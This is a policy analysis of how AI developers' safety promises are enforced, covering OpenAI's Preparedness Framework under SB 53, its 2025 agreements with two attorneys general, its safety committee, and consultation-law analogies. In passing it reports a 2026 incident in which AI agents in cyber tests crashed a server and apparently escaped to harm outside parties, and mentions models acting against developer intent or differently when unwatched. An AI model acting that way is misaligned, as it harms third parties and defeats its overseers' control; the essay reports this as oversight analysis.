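Other passages of the new framework are only slightly firmer. When OpenAI assesses whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, it considers additional evidence "such as" expert consultations and third-party evaluations. This arguably obliges the company to consider an outside evaluation it already has, but not to commission one. The framework also provides that OpenAI "will" present material updates of the text to the SSC, the safety committee of its nonprofit's board, "for oversight". It does not specify whether the committee sees an update before it takes effect or can reject it, so OpenAI may have promised only to notify the committee.

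The old promise may still be legally binding despite the new document. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks, and the Preparedness Framework fits that description well. OpenAI also says that the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices". California could argue that both are binding, whichever one OpenAI names as its framework. OpenAI would answer that the law requires "a" framework and that it has identified which one. No court has decided the question.

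The rule against false statements is a safer route for the attorney general, because it covers any materially misleading statement about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the statement appears. OpenAI could break this rule by continuing to advertise that it works with third parties after it had stopped, even if the Preparedness Framework were not legally binding. But as under ordinary deception law, OpenAI could avoid liability by openly deleting the sentence. In Europe, the word "may" protects OpenAI less, because a public summary does not release it from the commitments it accepted when it signed the Code.

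### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

A complaint from the law's first weeks suggests that even a definite promise can be hard to enforce. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and treated it as its first model with "High" cyber capability. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the release violated SB 53. It argued that the Preparedness Framework required safeguards against a model at that level acting contrary to its developer's intentions, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. The complaint rested on the old framework because the new one did not yet exist.

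OpenAI denied breaking the law. It conceded that its framework's wording was ambiguous, but said it had meant to require the safeguards only for a model that could also work on its own for long periods. It judged that GPT-5.3-Codex could not do this.

There is no public record of a penalty or a court ruling on the complaint. In September, Not For Private Gain mentioned only that "some have claimed" a violation. When Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face incident, he relied on public nuisance and the Unfair Competition Law. He did not mention GPT-5.3-Codex, but that does not show that the release was lawful. He may have thought the evidence was weak, or he may have seen little point in litigating an ambiguous sentence for $1 million when he could sue over a much more serious incident.

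If a similar case reaches a court, the judge will have to decide whose reading of an unclear framework counts. The developer will argue that it knows best what it meant, but the public has only the text, and a developer that could choose the convenient reading afterwards would hardly be bound. SB 53's good-faith exemption would not clearly help the developer, because it covers statements, not failures to comply with a framework. The same dispute could easily arise over a promise to consult on "major" models. A developer can prevent it by defining "major", but a more exact definition also makes it easier for the state to prove a breach.

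### Proposals for mandatory testing

Some proposals would avoid the problem by requiring outside testing regardless of what a developer has promised. OpenAI made one in "Democratic Governance of Frontier AI", a policy paper it released on 2 June 2026, five days after it published the framework with the word "may". According to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models for government safety reviews*, the paper calls for a binding national framework that would require independent audits and make the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, test the most powerful models before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* adds that OpenAI wants federal law to adopt the approach of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315.

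A company may have reason to ask for a legal duty that it declined to write into its own framework, because a statute would also delay its competitors, while a promise binds only the developer that makes it. The Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315 in the Illinois legislature, so they seem willing to accept at least some outside checks that apply to everyone. The Decoder suspects a mixture of genuine concern and self-interest, because compulsory government reviews would favour large, well-funded companies and could shut cheaper Chinese models out of the American market.

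The day before OpenAI published its paper, the White House took a different position. An executive order created a framework that lets developers submit models for government testing before release, and it explicitly ruled out mandatory approval. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have circulated a draft "Great American AI Act". According to DLA Piper, the draft would have the federal government license independent organisations, which large developers would have to hire as auditors. The auditors would then answer to the government as well as to the company paying them, but the developer would still decide whether to release a model.

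Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a stricter bill in September 2025 that would require developers to submit their most advanced systems to a Department of Energy testing programme. A developer that refused could not lawfully release its system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. Because the fine grows with the length of the breach, it would be much harder to treat as a cost of doing business than SB 53's maximum fine. However, the bill would not ban the release of a system that did poorly in the tests, as long as its developer had taken part.

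Mandatory testing would require the developer to consult, but a legislature would still have to decide what happens after a bad result. If the developer may release the model anyway, the law requires only consultation. If the government can block the release, it has an approval right and needs a standard for refusing and a deadline for deciding.

Grande (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI separately renewed their calls for tighter guardrails and pointed to their companies' recent decisions to pause the testing and release of models that did not meet safety standards. Those pauses show that a developer can stop without being ordered to. They are weaker evidence that voluntary restraint is enough, because each company chose when to stop and could choose when to resume, and a competitor that kept going would not have broken any promise of its own.

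## OpenAI's 2025 agreements with two attorneys general

In October 2025, OpenAI gave the attorneys general of California and Delaware about twenty written promises on how it would govern itself. They are probably the most detailed promises any AI developer has made to an overseer. OpenAI needed both officials to allow its restructuring, so the promises give some idea of what an overseer asks for when it has bargaining power.

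### Why the attorneys general could bargain

OpenAI began as a Delaware nonprofit with its headquarters in California, and both states supervise charities. California's attorney general is responsible for protecting charitable assets held in the state, even if the nonprofit was incorporated elsewhere. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Either official could have asked a court to stop a transaction that treated the charity unfairly.

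OpenAI's first plan, announced in December 2024, was open to that challenge. A new for-profit company would have run the whole business, leaving the nonprofit to do charitable work in fields such as health care and education. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points out that the attorneys general would then have lost nearly all oversight of the business, because their authority over it comes through the nonprofit.

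In May 2025 OpenAI changed the plan and kept the nonprofit in control. In a letter to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the board had decided this after consulting civic leaders and "engagement with your office" and Delaware's. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, describes this involvement as "engagement and prompting". Each side had an interest in how it described the events, but they agree that the officials were involved before the plan changed. Even an unsuccessful lawsuit could have hurt OpenAI, because part of SoftBank's planned investment depended on OpenAI completing the restructuring by the end of 2025, and a court case could easily have lasted longer.

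### What the California memorandum requires

The California Attorney General (2025) signed a 28-clause memorandum of understanding with OpenAI on 27 October 2025. It covers the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, and the business, OpenAI Group PBC, which is a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose). The nonprofit holds special "Class N" shares that let it appoint the business's directors. The clauses below give someone outside the business's management a say or a right to information.

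| Clause | What OpenAI promised | To whom | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | The business needs prior written approval for six kinds of corporate change | Nonprofit | Approval right |
| 9, 11 | The SSC has an "effective approval right" on safety and security and can halt releases | SSC | Approval right |
| 9 | OpenAI sends the contract that gives the SSC this right, and any material amendment | Attorney general | Notify |
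| 11 | The nonprofit gives advance notice of material changes to the SSC's authority | Attorney general | Notify |
| 17 | The business reports at least once a year on progress toward its mission | Public | Notify |
| 18 | Senior staff of the business are available to meet quarterly, and members of a nonprofit board committee twice a year | Attorney general | Notify |
| 19 | The nonprofit gives 21 days' notice before it consents to four kinds of corporate change | Attorney general | Notify |

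The nonprofit and its committee hold all the approval rights, while the attorney general is entitled only to information. No clause requires OpenAI to consult him.

The SSC had much less power when OpenAI's board created it in May 2024. It made recommendations to the full board, and its members included the chief executive, Sam Altman (OpenAI, 2024). Under the memorandum, the committee can require safety measures, including a halt to a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Its chair, Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the business's board but may attend that board's meetings and receives the information its directors get.

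Clauses 9 and 11 could have different effects if the committee does nothing. Its silence would block a release under clause 9's approval right, but not under clause 11's power to halt releases. Clause 9 also qualifies the approval right as "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring, and outsiders do not know what that practice was. OpenAI has published neither the contract that creates the right nor the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority. Not For Private Gain adds that OpenAI has not explained which decisions it counts as "safety and security". The attorney general is probably better informed, since clause 9 entitles him to the contract.

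On safety and security issues, Clause 8 requires the business's directors and the members of the SSC to consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' profits. The rule is strict as written, but a director who wants to release a model for commercial reasons can nearly always argue that the release will benefit humanity. The scholar Alnoor Ebrahim, quoted in Fortune (2026), raises a related objection. He thinks it will be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety when the mission does not explicitly mention it. Clause 4 helps a little by requiring the business to publish the OpenAI Charter, an older statement of principles that covers long-term safety.

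The quarterly meetings under clause 18 could serve as consultation if OpenAI chose to discuss an upcoming release. The clause requires only an agenda agreed in advance and "timely information" about operations and progress toward the mission. OpenAI could finish testing a model and release it between two meetings without ever mentioning the model.

Clause 19 is the most exact. It requires 21 days' notice of a change of control of the business, a change to its mission, a reduction in the rights of the Class N shares (including the sole right to appoint directors), or a move of either headquarters out of California. A notice that omits any material fact does not count as filed, so OpenAI cannot use up the 21 days by sending a vague summary. The clause defines the trigger, the timing, the information required and the time to reply more clearly than most promises to consult do. The nonprofit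 doesn't have to consider or answer the attorney general's reply, but he may not need it to, because 21 days is long enough for him to prepare a case and ask a judge to intervene.

Under clause 20, the attorney general can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, but only to review transactions that need 21 days' notice, such as a merger. His office lacks technical knowledge, and the clause gives him no way to charge the nonprofit for an engineer to study a dangerous model.

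That limit fits the rest of the document, which mostly protects the nonprofit's control of the business. OpenAI need not consult or even notify the attorney general before it releases a model, so the state relies almost entirely on the SSC to oversee releases. OpenAI also has no specific duty to tell him about a safety incident, and the memorandum sets no penalty for breaking any clause.

### Delaware's version

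Jennings obtained nearly the same commitments, including the SSC's power to halt releases and advance notice of significant changes in governance. Only California required OpenAI to keep its headquarters in the state and to give notice of a move. California's document is a signed agreement, while Delaware's is a Statement of No Objection that Jennings issued on the condition that OpenAI made the commitments.

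If OpenAI broke a commitment, Jennings could argue that it had not met the condition on which she let the restructuring proceed. She could also rely on her general authority over Delaware nonprofits. That authority may matter more than the wording of her statement, because both boards owe their duties under Delaware law, and California's memorandum refers to that law when it describes those duties. OpenAI would also still have its commitments to Delaware if a later California attorney general agreed to end the memorandum.

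### Is the memorandum binding?

This memorandum of understanding reads like a contract, although many such memoranda have no legal force. The parties "agreed" to its terms, and its signers confirmed that they had authority to bind them. Both parties accept the San Francisco Superior Court for any dispute (clause 24), and neither can end the agreement without the other's written consent (clause 27). The attorney general also gave something valuable in return by promising in clause 22 that he "shall not object" to the restructuring. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), summarising a Politico report, calls the memorandum a "binding agreement". That description seems right for the memorandum as a whole, although no court is known to have ruled on the question.

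OpenAI would have better arguments about particular clauses. The memorandum calls OpenAI's promises "Representations" that it will implement "as part of the Recapitalization" (the restructuring), so OpenAI could argue that it kept some of them simply by setting up the promised structure. If the nonprofit and the business signed the contract that clause 9 requires, and the business later ignored an SSC decision, OpenAI might say that this breached only the contract, which only the nonprofit could enforce, and not the memorandum. The attorney general could reply that under clause 11 the SSC "will continue to have" its authority, and that a committee the business can ignore does not have an "effective" approval right. The attorney general's reading seems more natural.

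Another difficulty is that the memorandum defines the parties as the attorney general and the nonprofit, but several of its promises concern what the business will do. If the business failed to publish its annual report, the attorney general's simplest claim would probably be against the nonprofit, for not making the business publish it. The nonprofit would struggle to argue that it had no control over the business, since it appoints the business's directors.

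Members of the public would struggle to sue, as with most government contracts, even though Bonta signed "on behalf of the People of the State of California". They can only try to persuade him to act. In May 2026, after several earlier requests, EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 Californian civic groups, asked him to investigate OpenAI's contract with the chip company Cerebras, according to Russell in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties*. Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the board member Adam D'Angelo personally held shares in Cerebras, according to the critics' *OpenAI Report Card*.

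Even without a stated penalty, a court could order OpenAI to take a specific step, such as appointing a director or publishing a report. It could also delay a change of control until OpenAI had given proper notice. It could order the business to wait for the Safety and Security Committee's decision on a release, but it would be very reluctant to tell the committee what to decide. Damages would be hard to obtain, because a missed meeting causes the people of California no measurable financial loss.

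The attorney general also keeps his existing powers, since clause 28 reserves all his rights. Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could in principle intervene if the SSC allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. They would have to show that the SSC's members had breached their duties to the nonprofit, which is difficult because courts usually defer to directors' judgment.

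### Leverage after the deal closed

The attorneys general had the most leverage just before 28 October 2025, when OpenAI completed the restructuring, because they could still threaten to hold up something OpenAI badly wanted. After that, they had to prove a breach. Clause 22 made the promise not to object conditional on OpenAI having disclosed all material facts, so Bonta could in theory reopen the matter if OpenAI had hidden any. But undoing the restructuring would now disrupt investors who had relied on it. An official whose job is to protect charitable assets also can't easily threaten to undo it, because that could damage the nonprofit's own stake in the business, which was worth about $130 billion when the deal closed and close to $200 billion by September 2026.

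The Not For Private Gain coalition thinks oversight might nevertheless increase in practice. Before the deal, the attorneys general had broad powers over OpenAI that they could leave unused, but now they have regular meetings and specific terms to check. The coalition is probably right that a specific duty is easier to police than a general one, although regular meetings do not restore the power to refuse.

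OpenAI's plan to sell shares to the public, possibly in 2027, gives the states some leverage again. A dispute over who controls the company would worry investors, and any change to the Class N shares' rights would need 21 days' notice. But the nonprofit keeps control only while it holds the Class N shares, and clause 2 leaves its board free to give them up. The attorney general would get notice of the resulting change of control, but would have to go to court to stop it.

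### The SSC's record

The best evidence that the SSC uses its power is Kolter's sworn testimony in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. As Not For Private Gain quotes him, the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay" of models, and had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. This suggests that the committee is more than a formality. But the coalition notes that the details of when and why the committee used its powers are missing, so outsiders cannot judge whether it stopped something dangerous or briefly delayed a release to get more paperwork. Kolter also testified that the committee had met no pushback, so his testimony is little guide to what would happen if it blocked a release that management was determined to make.

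According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to its cyber tests on 27 June 2026 but advised that stopping them "was not required". After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI fixed it and resumed the tests three days later, shortly before the Hugging Face attack. The coalition could not establish whether anyone told the SSC. The committee's authority covers the development of models as well as their release, so it could arguably have stopped the tests. That authority has little effect, though, if nobody brings the decision to the committee. OpenAI later announced that the committee would oversee its investigation of the incident.

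Critics also doubt that the committee has enough help. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to oversee the business. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that the nonprofit's hires announced in March 2026 were for grantmaking, finance and operations, and that it was still looking for an executive director. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in Musk's case that the business "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

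The lack of visible staff doesn't prove a breach, because the SSC may use employees of the business. Clause 13 requires the business to give the nonprofit whatever staff and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge, and if the two disagree, the nonprofit's board decides. So if the SSC lacks staff, the nonprofit's directors could insist that the business provide them. They apparently have not done so, perhaps because nearly all of them are also directors of the business.

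### Compliance with the other promises

To reduce that overlap, Clause 14 gave OpenAI one year to have at least one director, besides the SSC's chair, who serves only on the nonprofit's board. In July 2026 OpenAI appointed bank executives David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY to its boards (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Each joined both boards, so neither met this requirement. Not For Private Gain also noted that their companies are significant customers of OpenAI.

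On 9 September the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, a prominent researcher on AI alignment, would join its board and the SSC. He is only a non-voting observer on the business's board. In their report card, the critics accept that this met the requirement but call it the "bare minimum", because only two of the nonprofit's eleven directors are now not on the business's board. California's clause requires a "current" nonprofit director, which might mean someone who was already on the nonprofit's board in October 2025. If so, one of the existing directors should have left the business's board. Delaware's commitment requires only that two nonprofit directors not be on the business's board, which Christiano's appointment clearly satisfies.

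Christiano's appointment probably strengthens the committee more than the count suggests. When he joined, he wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*). A director who says this publicly seems less likely than most to approve a release because management wants it. However, the appointment limits his work as a senior adviser at CAISI, the US government's testing centre. He now has to stay out of all its model evaluations and anything there that concerns OpenAI.

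OpenAI's compliance with the annual report requirement is more doubtful. OpenAI had not published a report by September 2026 and appears not to have done so by early December. Clause 17 requires reports "at least annually" but gives no date for the first. Not For Private Gain took it to be due about a year after the restructuring, which is the obvious reading. OpenAI could reply that it may wait until after its first full calendar year to report. Under either reading, the public still lacks the only document OpenAI promised to everyone.

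There is also no public record of how often OpenAI's leaders meet the attorneys general or what they discuss. Bonta's lawsuit of November 2026 gives some reason to doubt that the meetings have provided adequate information. His complaint describes OpenAI's answers to his subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information" along with blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI maintains that it has engaged constructively. A subpoena is a separate legal demand, so a poor answer to one does not by itself break clause 18, but Bonta would have needed subpoenas less if the meetings had given him the information he wanted.

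### Why the lawsuit rests on other law

Bonta did not sue for breach of the memorandum. International Business Times UK lists only two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance, which offer him penalties and court orders that fit the incident better.

The memorandum would have been an awkward basis for the case. The most relevant promise is clause 12, under which OpenAI will "continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others". The words are broad enough to include people harmed by escaped agents, but OpenAI could satisfy them with almost any safety measure. A claim under clause 8 would need evidence that the business's directors had put profit ahead of the mission when they decided how to test the models. Bonta may find such evidence in the documents OpenAI must hand over in the lawsuit, and the memorandum allows him to bring that claim later.

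## How the overseer's power affects the value of the promise

OpenAI's 2025 memorandum gave its Safety and Security Committee a right to halt releases, and gave California's attorney general a right to regular meetings. On paper, the committee has far more authority over releases than the attorney general does. Its actual ability to change what OpenAI does depends on things the memorandum mostly leaves open, such as how much the committee knows and how long it has to decide. The influence of an overseer that a developer has only promised to consult depends on the same things.

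### Where effective power comes from

An overseer's effective power has seven main sources. To form a useful view, the overseer needs **information** about the model, the **expertise** to interpret it and enough **time** to do so. It also needs **independence**, because an evaluator that hopes for another contract from the developer may soften its warnings. A **public voice** or the ability to **delay** or **punish** the developer makes the overseer's view harder to ignore.

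An overseer can be effective without some powers, but rarely without information. An attorney general who could sue over a dangerous release has little influence on it if he first learns of the danger from a newspaper. An institute that can't sue or fine anyone may still get a flaw fixed within days by demonstrating it to the developer's engineers.

### Vetoes that decide nothing

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) similarly distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In its model, a superior and a subordinate choose among projects that look alike at first. Each investigates, and learns either exactly what every project is worth or nothing. If the superior learns the facts, she picks her favourite project. If only the subordinate learns them, he recommends his own favourite, and she approves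 it because she might choose something worse by herself.

Suppose a safety committee with an approval right has a 20% chance of learning enough to judge for itself, while management has a 90% chance. The committee makes its own choice in 20% of cases. In another 72% (0.8 × 0.9) it approves whatever management proposes, and in the remaining 8% nobody knows enough to propose anything. The committee's expected benefit, before the cost of investigating, is

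E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

where E and e are the two chances of learning the facts, B is the value to the committee of its favourite project, and α is the share of that value it can expect from management's favourite. If α is one half, the committee gets 56% of what it could have had with full information.

Overload and urgency both lower E. A superior with too many subordinates has less time for each, and one with a short deadline makes only a cursory check. Aghion and Tirole give the example of outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they get involved only once it is finished. A committee that first hears of a model a week before launch is in a similar position.

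The superior acts as a rubber stamp only if she would rather approve a project she knows little about than have none, which may not be true for AI. If one of the possible projects would do her real harm, she can withhold approval until the subordinate gives her verifiable evidence that the proposed project isn't the harmful one. An uninformed committee with an approval right can therefore demand proof of safety, if it is willing to delay the release. A committee with only a right to be consulted can ask for the same proof, but it can't block the release if the developer refuses.

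In the model, even a body without a veto can decide in practice. When a developer promises to consult a testing institute, the developer keeps the formal authority and the institute advises. The institute may know far more than the executives about chemical weapons, for example. If the two sides want roughly similar things, the executives will usually do best to follow the institute's recommendation.

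Formal authority can even reduce what an overseer is told. In the model, when a superior has the right to decide, her subordinate gains by helping her investigate only if the share of his best outcome he expects from her informed decision exceeds his own chance of learning the facts. If management expects to keep 60% of what it wants when an informed committee decides, and has a 90% chance of learning the facts itself, it does better to keep quiet. A subordinate who holds the right to decide has nothing to fear from an informed superior, because she can't overrule him. On this reasoning, a developer might be more candid with an adviser than with a body that could block its release. But Aghion and Tirole doubt that this result would hold in every extension of their model, and a developer may also withhold information from an adviser because it fears leaks or lawsuits.

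### The sceptic's argument

A sceptic could accept all this and still think that promises to consult weak overseers are worthless. The argument has three premises:

1. A promise to consult matters only if it changes decisions.
2. Developers change their decisions only under threat.
3. A weak overseer can't threaten anyone.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but each is too strong.

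Developers sometimes change their decisions because they learn something. Suppose an institute convinces a developer that a model has a 10% chance of causing an accident that would cost the developer $1 billion. The expected loss is $100 million, so the developer should accept a delay that costs $80 million, even if nobody would punish it for refusing. If the institute convinces it that the chance is only 5%, the expected loss is $50 million and the developer releases the model on schedule. The developer has much less reason to listen if the accident would mostly hurt other people.

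The developer also has to believe the institute. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed advice from a better-informed sender to a receiver who makes the decision. If the two want somewhat different decisions, the sender has reason to exaggerate, so it can't credibly report exactly what it knows. It can credibly report only which of several ranges the truth lies in, and its advice is more informative when the two sides' preferences are closer.

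In the best-known example of this model, risk is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The developer wants a level of caution equal to the risk, and the institute wants 0.1 more. If the institute gave exact figures, it would be tempted to add 0.1 to each, and the developer would learn to discount them. The institute can credibly report only whether the risk is above or below 0.3. The developer responds to "below" with caution of 0.15 and to "above" with 0.65, the averages of the two ranges. At a risk of exactly 0.3, the institute wants caution of 0.4, halfway between those responses, so it has no reason to lie when the risk is above or below that threshold. If the gap between what the two sides want reaches 0.25, the institute always prefers to report high risk, and the developer learns nothing from the report.

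This limit applies to claims that the developer can't check. If an institute hands over a prompt that reliably makes the model give dangerous instructions, the engineers can try it themselves and don't need to trust the institute. Trust matters much more for judgments such as "this model may behave differently once it knows nobody is watching", where the institute has to persuade the developer that it isn't just more cautious by temperament.

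An overseer that can't punish anyone can still threaten a developer through delay and publicity. A promise to wait 30 days for a reply delays the developer even if the reply is useless, and it gives employees, journalists and officials time to react. Consultation also leaves a written record, which can serve as evidence for those who do have the power to punish. If the overseer warned in March of a flaw that caused an accident in June, the developer can't easily tell a court that nobody could have foreseen it.

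If the sceptic means that only changes to the developer's decisions matter, that record also counts against the premise, because customers, investors and legislators may decide differently if they know what the overseer advised.

The sceptic can fairly reply that consultation may make those other decisions worse. People may trust a model that the experts advised against, and legislators may drop a bill because outside review already seems to be happening. A promise to consult a weak overseer could then do more harm than no promise. The danger is greatest when the overseer has agreed to keep its advice secret, because nobody can then correct these impressions. It is much smaller if the overseer may at least say publicly that it objected.

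Consulting an overseer therefore achieves almost nothing, as the sceptic claims, if the developer neither trusts its judgment nor can verify its evidence, the overseer can't speak publicly or cause delay, and nobody else will act on its findings.

### When a developer keeps its promise

A developer can't learn from an overseer it never asks. Whether it asks depends partly on what it would lose by skipping the consultation. A purely self-interested developer keeps the promise if

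p × (F + R) > G

where p is the probability that somebody detects the breach, F is the penalty, R is the loss of reputation and G is the gain from skipping.

Suppose skipping would gain the developer $50 million, perhaps by getting a model to market before a competitor's. The penalty is $40 million, but there is only a 30% chance that anyone notices, and the overseer has no public voice, so the developer expects no loss of reputation. The expected cost is 0.3 × $40 million, or $12 million, and the developer breaks its promise. If the chance of detection is 90% and publicity would cost another $30 million, the expected cost is 0.9 × $70 million, or $63 million, and it keeps the promise. The figures are invented, but changing one thing at a time shows that neither improvement is enough by itself:

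| Chance of detection | Penalty only ($40m) | Penalty and lost reputation ($70m) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | $12m | $21m |
| 90% | $36m | $63m |

Only the last figure exceeds the $50 million gain. With total losses of $70 million, the chance of detection has to be above 71%.

An overseer that can't impose a penalty can still raise the probability of detection (p) if it knows enough about the developer's plans to notice that it hasn't been consulted, and the reputational loss (R) if people listen when it complains. Where the legal penalty is small, most of the deterrence has to come from reputation. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so a developer with $50 million to gain from one violation would have to expect more than $49 million in reputational damage to be deterred, even if detection were certain.

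The calculation should also include the value of the advice. If the developer thinks the institute's findings are worth $40 million, the net gain from skipping the consultation falls to $10 million, and even the weak threat of $12 million is enough to deter it. But the developer probably values the advice least when it expects the advice to be unwelcome.

This inequality predicts only whether the developer consults the overseer. Whether the developer then follows the advice depends on how convincing the advice is and on what the developer would lose by following or rejecting it.

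Outsiders can't easily tell from the results whether a developer heeds its overseer. An overseer that never objects may be a rubber stamp, or the developer may fix problems in advance because it expects an objection. Aghion and Tirole likewise note that a count of how often superiors overrule subordinates has to allow for proposals that subordinates never made because they knew the answer would be no.

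### Endangered species: advice backed by a penalty

Section 7 of the US Endangered Species Act is a large-scale test of a duty to consult. A federal agency must consult an expert body, either the Fish and Wildlife Service or the National Marine Fisheries Service, before it builds, funds or permits anything that may affect a protected species. If that body concludes that the project would jeopardise the species' existence, it must suggest any reasonable alternatives it believes would avoid this. The agency still decides whether and how to go ahead.

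The U.S. Supreme Court's *Bennett v. Spear* (1997) describes how much weight this advice can carry. In 1992 the Bureau of Reclamation, which runs an irrigation project in Oregon and California, notified the Fish and Wildlife Service that the project might affect two endangered species of fish. The Service concluded that the project was likely to jeopardise both and recommended minimum water levels in two reservoirs, which the Bureau agreed to maintain. Ranchers and irrigation districts, who expected to get less water, sued the Service. The government argued that the Service had only given advice, so any loss would come from the Bureau's own decision.

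The court unanimously disagreed, holding that the Service's opinion was advisory in theory but had a "powerful coercive effect" in practice. The Act makes it an offence to "take" a protected animal, which includes killing it and can include badly damaging its habitat. An agency that follows the conditions in the opinion is safe from that charge. If it departs from them, it must record its reasons and loses that protection. Anyone who knowingly takes a protected animal risks civil fines of up to $25,000 per violation, criminal fines of up to $50,000 and a year in prison. The government conceded that agencies very rarely go ahead with an action the Service has found likely to jeopardise a species.

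The Service has great power in practice, even though it has no veto, and the sceptic can fairly point out that this power comes from a threat. The statute creates that threat, rather than any power of the Service to punish agencies that ignore it. No similar law backs the advice of the US government's AI testing centre or the UK AISI, so a developer that releases a model against their advice commits no offence by doing so.

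*Novel data show expert wildlife agencies are important to endangered species protection* (Evans, Malcom and Li, 2019) examined 24,893 consultations that the National Marine Fisheries Service recorded between 2000 and 2017. Only 72, or 0.3%, ended in a finding of jeopardy. None of these findings stopped a project, because the Service offered an alternative every time.

The low number of jeopardy findings could mean that consultation is a formality, and Brandon (2015) reports that many scholars consider section 7 a "surprising failure". It could also mean that agencies design their projects to avoid such findings. The figures don't show which explanation is right, and they exclude projects that an agency decided by itself would have no effect on any protected species, since it needn't consult about those.

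In 22 of the 72 cases, the agency had concluded that its project would not harm a species, and the Service found that it would jeopardise that species. These cases are better evidence that the advice has value, because without consultation the projects could have gone ahead unchanged. Evans and colleagues assume that the Service was right whenever the two disagreed, and they did not measure whether the species recovered. The lead authors also worked for Defenders of Wildlife, a conservation group. They write that agencies usually erred by underestimating harm, but their table seems to show more overestimates. The 22 cases don't depend on that comparison, and they suggest that an agency can sincerely misjudge its own project, as a developer might misjudge its own model.

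Even this duty depends on resources. *Same law, diverging practice*, a comparison of how the two expert bodies handle consultations, notes that agencies are short of money and staff while the number of protected species rises. A penalty for ignoring expert advice helps much less if the experts have no time to study the project.

### P&O Ferries: a penalty the company could afford

On 17 March 2022 P&O Ferries dismissed nearly 800 seafarers without warning and replaced them with cheaper agency crews. British law required it to consult the unions at least 45 days before the first dismissal. According to the House of Commons' *Oral evidence* (2022), the company's chief executive, Peter Hebblethwaite, admitted to members of Parliament a week later that it had been required to consult the unions and said, "We chose not to do so."

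He argued that the company would otherwise have had to close, and that no union could have accepted the plan. When the committee's chair asked whether he had put it to the unions, he said he had not. Lloyd's List's *Law-breaking P&O Ferries set to escape penalties over seafarer sackings* also quotes him as saying that consultation "would have been a sham". Pretending to listen would indeed have been deceptive once the company had made up its mind, but the company created that problem by deciding before it consulted.

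P&O was certain to be caught, because the workers would know they had been dismissed, but the penalty did not deter it. The labour lawyer Alan Bogg told the same House of Commons hearing that the law capped the award for failing to consult at 90 days' pay per worker. An employer could therefore calculate the cost in advance and pay it instead of consulting. For a seafarer earning £36,000, the average Hebblethwaite gave for those on Jersey contracts, 90 days' pay is about £8,900. For 786 workers, the figure MPs later used, that comes to roughly £7 million.

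P&O offered much more than that, £36.5 million, to workers who gave up the right to further legal action. Hebblethwaite said the new crewing model cost about half as much as the old one. If all 786 had earned £36,000, the old payroll would have been about £28 million a year, so the saving could have covered the settlement in under three years. These sums are rough, and the settlement also covered other claims, such as unfair dismissal.

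P&O could still have saved on wages if it had consulted for 45 days, rejected everything the unions proposed and then dismissed the crews. By skipping consultation, it avoided the delay and whatever the unions might have done with the time, such as organising strikes or winning political support. Its willingness to take such a legal and public risk suggests it thought the unions had some power, even without a veto.

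A gap in the law may have protected P&O from a heavier penalty. An employer that fails to notify the British government of mass redundancies can face an unlimited fine. But P&O had registered its ships in Cyprus, Bermuda and the Bahamas, so it had to notify the authorities there, and it did so only on the day of the dismissals. Jason Chuah, a professor of maritime law, told MPs that the penalty provision didn't clearly cover that failure. A developer's promise could have the same defect if it named a new overseer but still penalized only a failure to consult the old one.

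Andrew Burns, a barrister who gave evidence alongside Bogg and Chuah, said that the vast majority of employers do consult because the penalties are serious, so the P&O case doesn't show that financial penalties are useless. British Airways and Centrica had recently reached deals with most or all of their staff after hard negotiations. A capped penalty may deter an ordinary employer but fail when the gain is unusually large and a rich parent company covers the bill, as P&O's owner, DP World, did. The largest AI developers have more money than P&O and perhaps more to gain from a few weeks' lead.

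Consultation would also have let the unions examine P&O's figures, and test its claim that it had no alternative, before the crews lost their jobs. The House of Commons record shows that at a later hearing, after France had outlawed the low-wage model, a committee chair told Hebblethwaite that the company now seemed able to afford higher pay. P&O's finances may have improved by then, so the remark doesn't prove that the original claim was false.

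## What happened when overseers could advise but not compel

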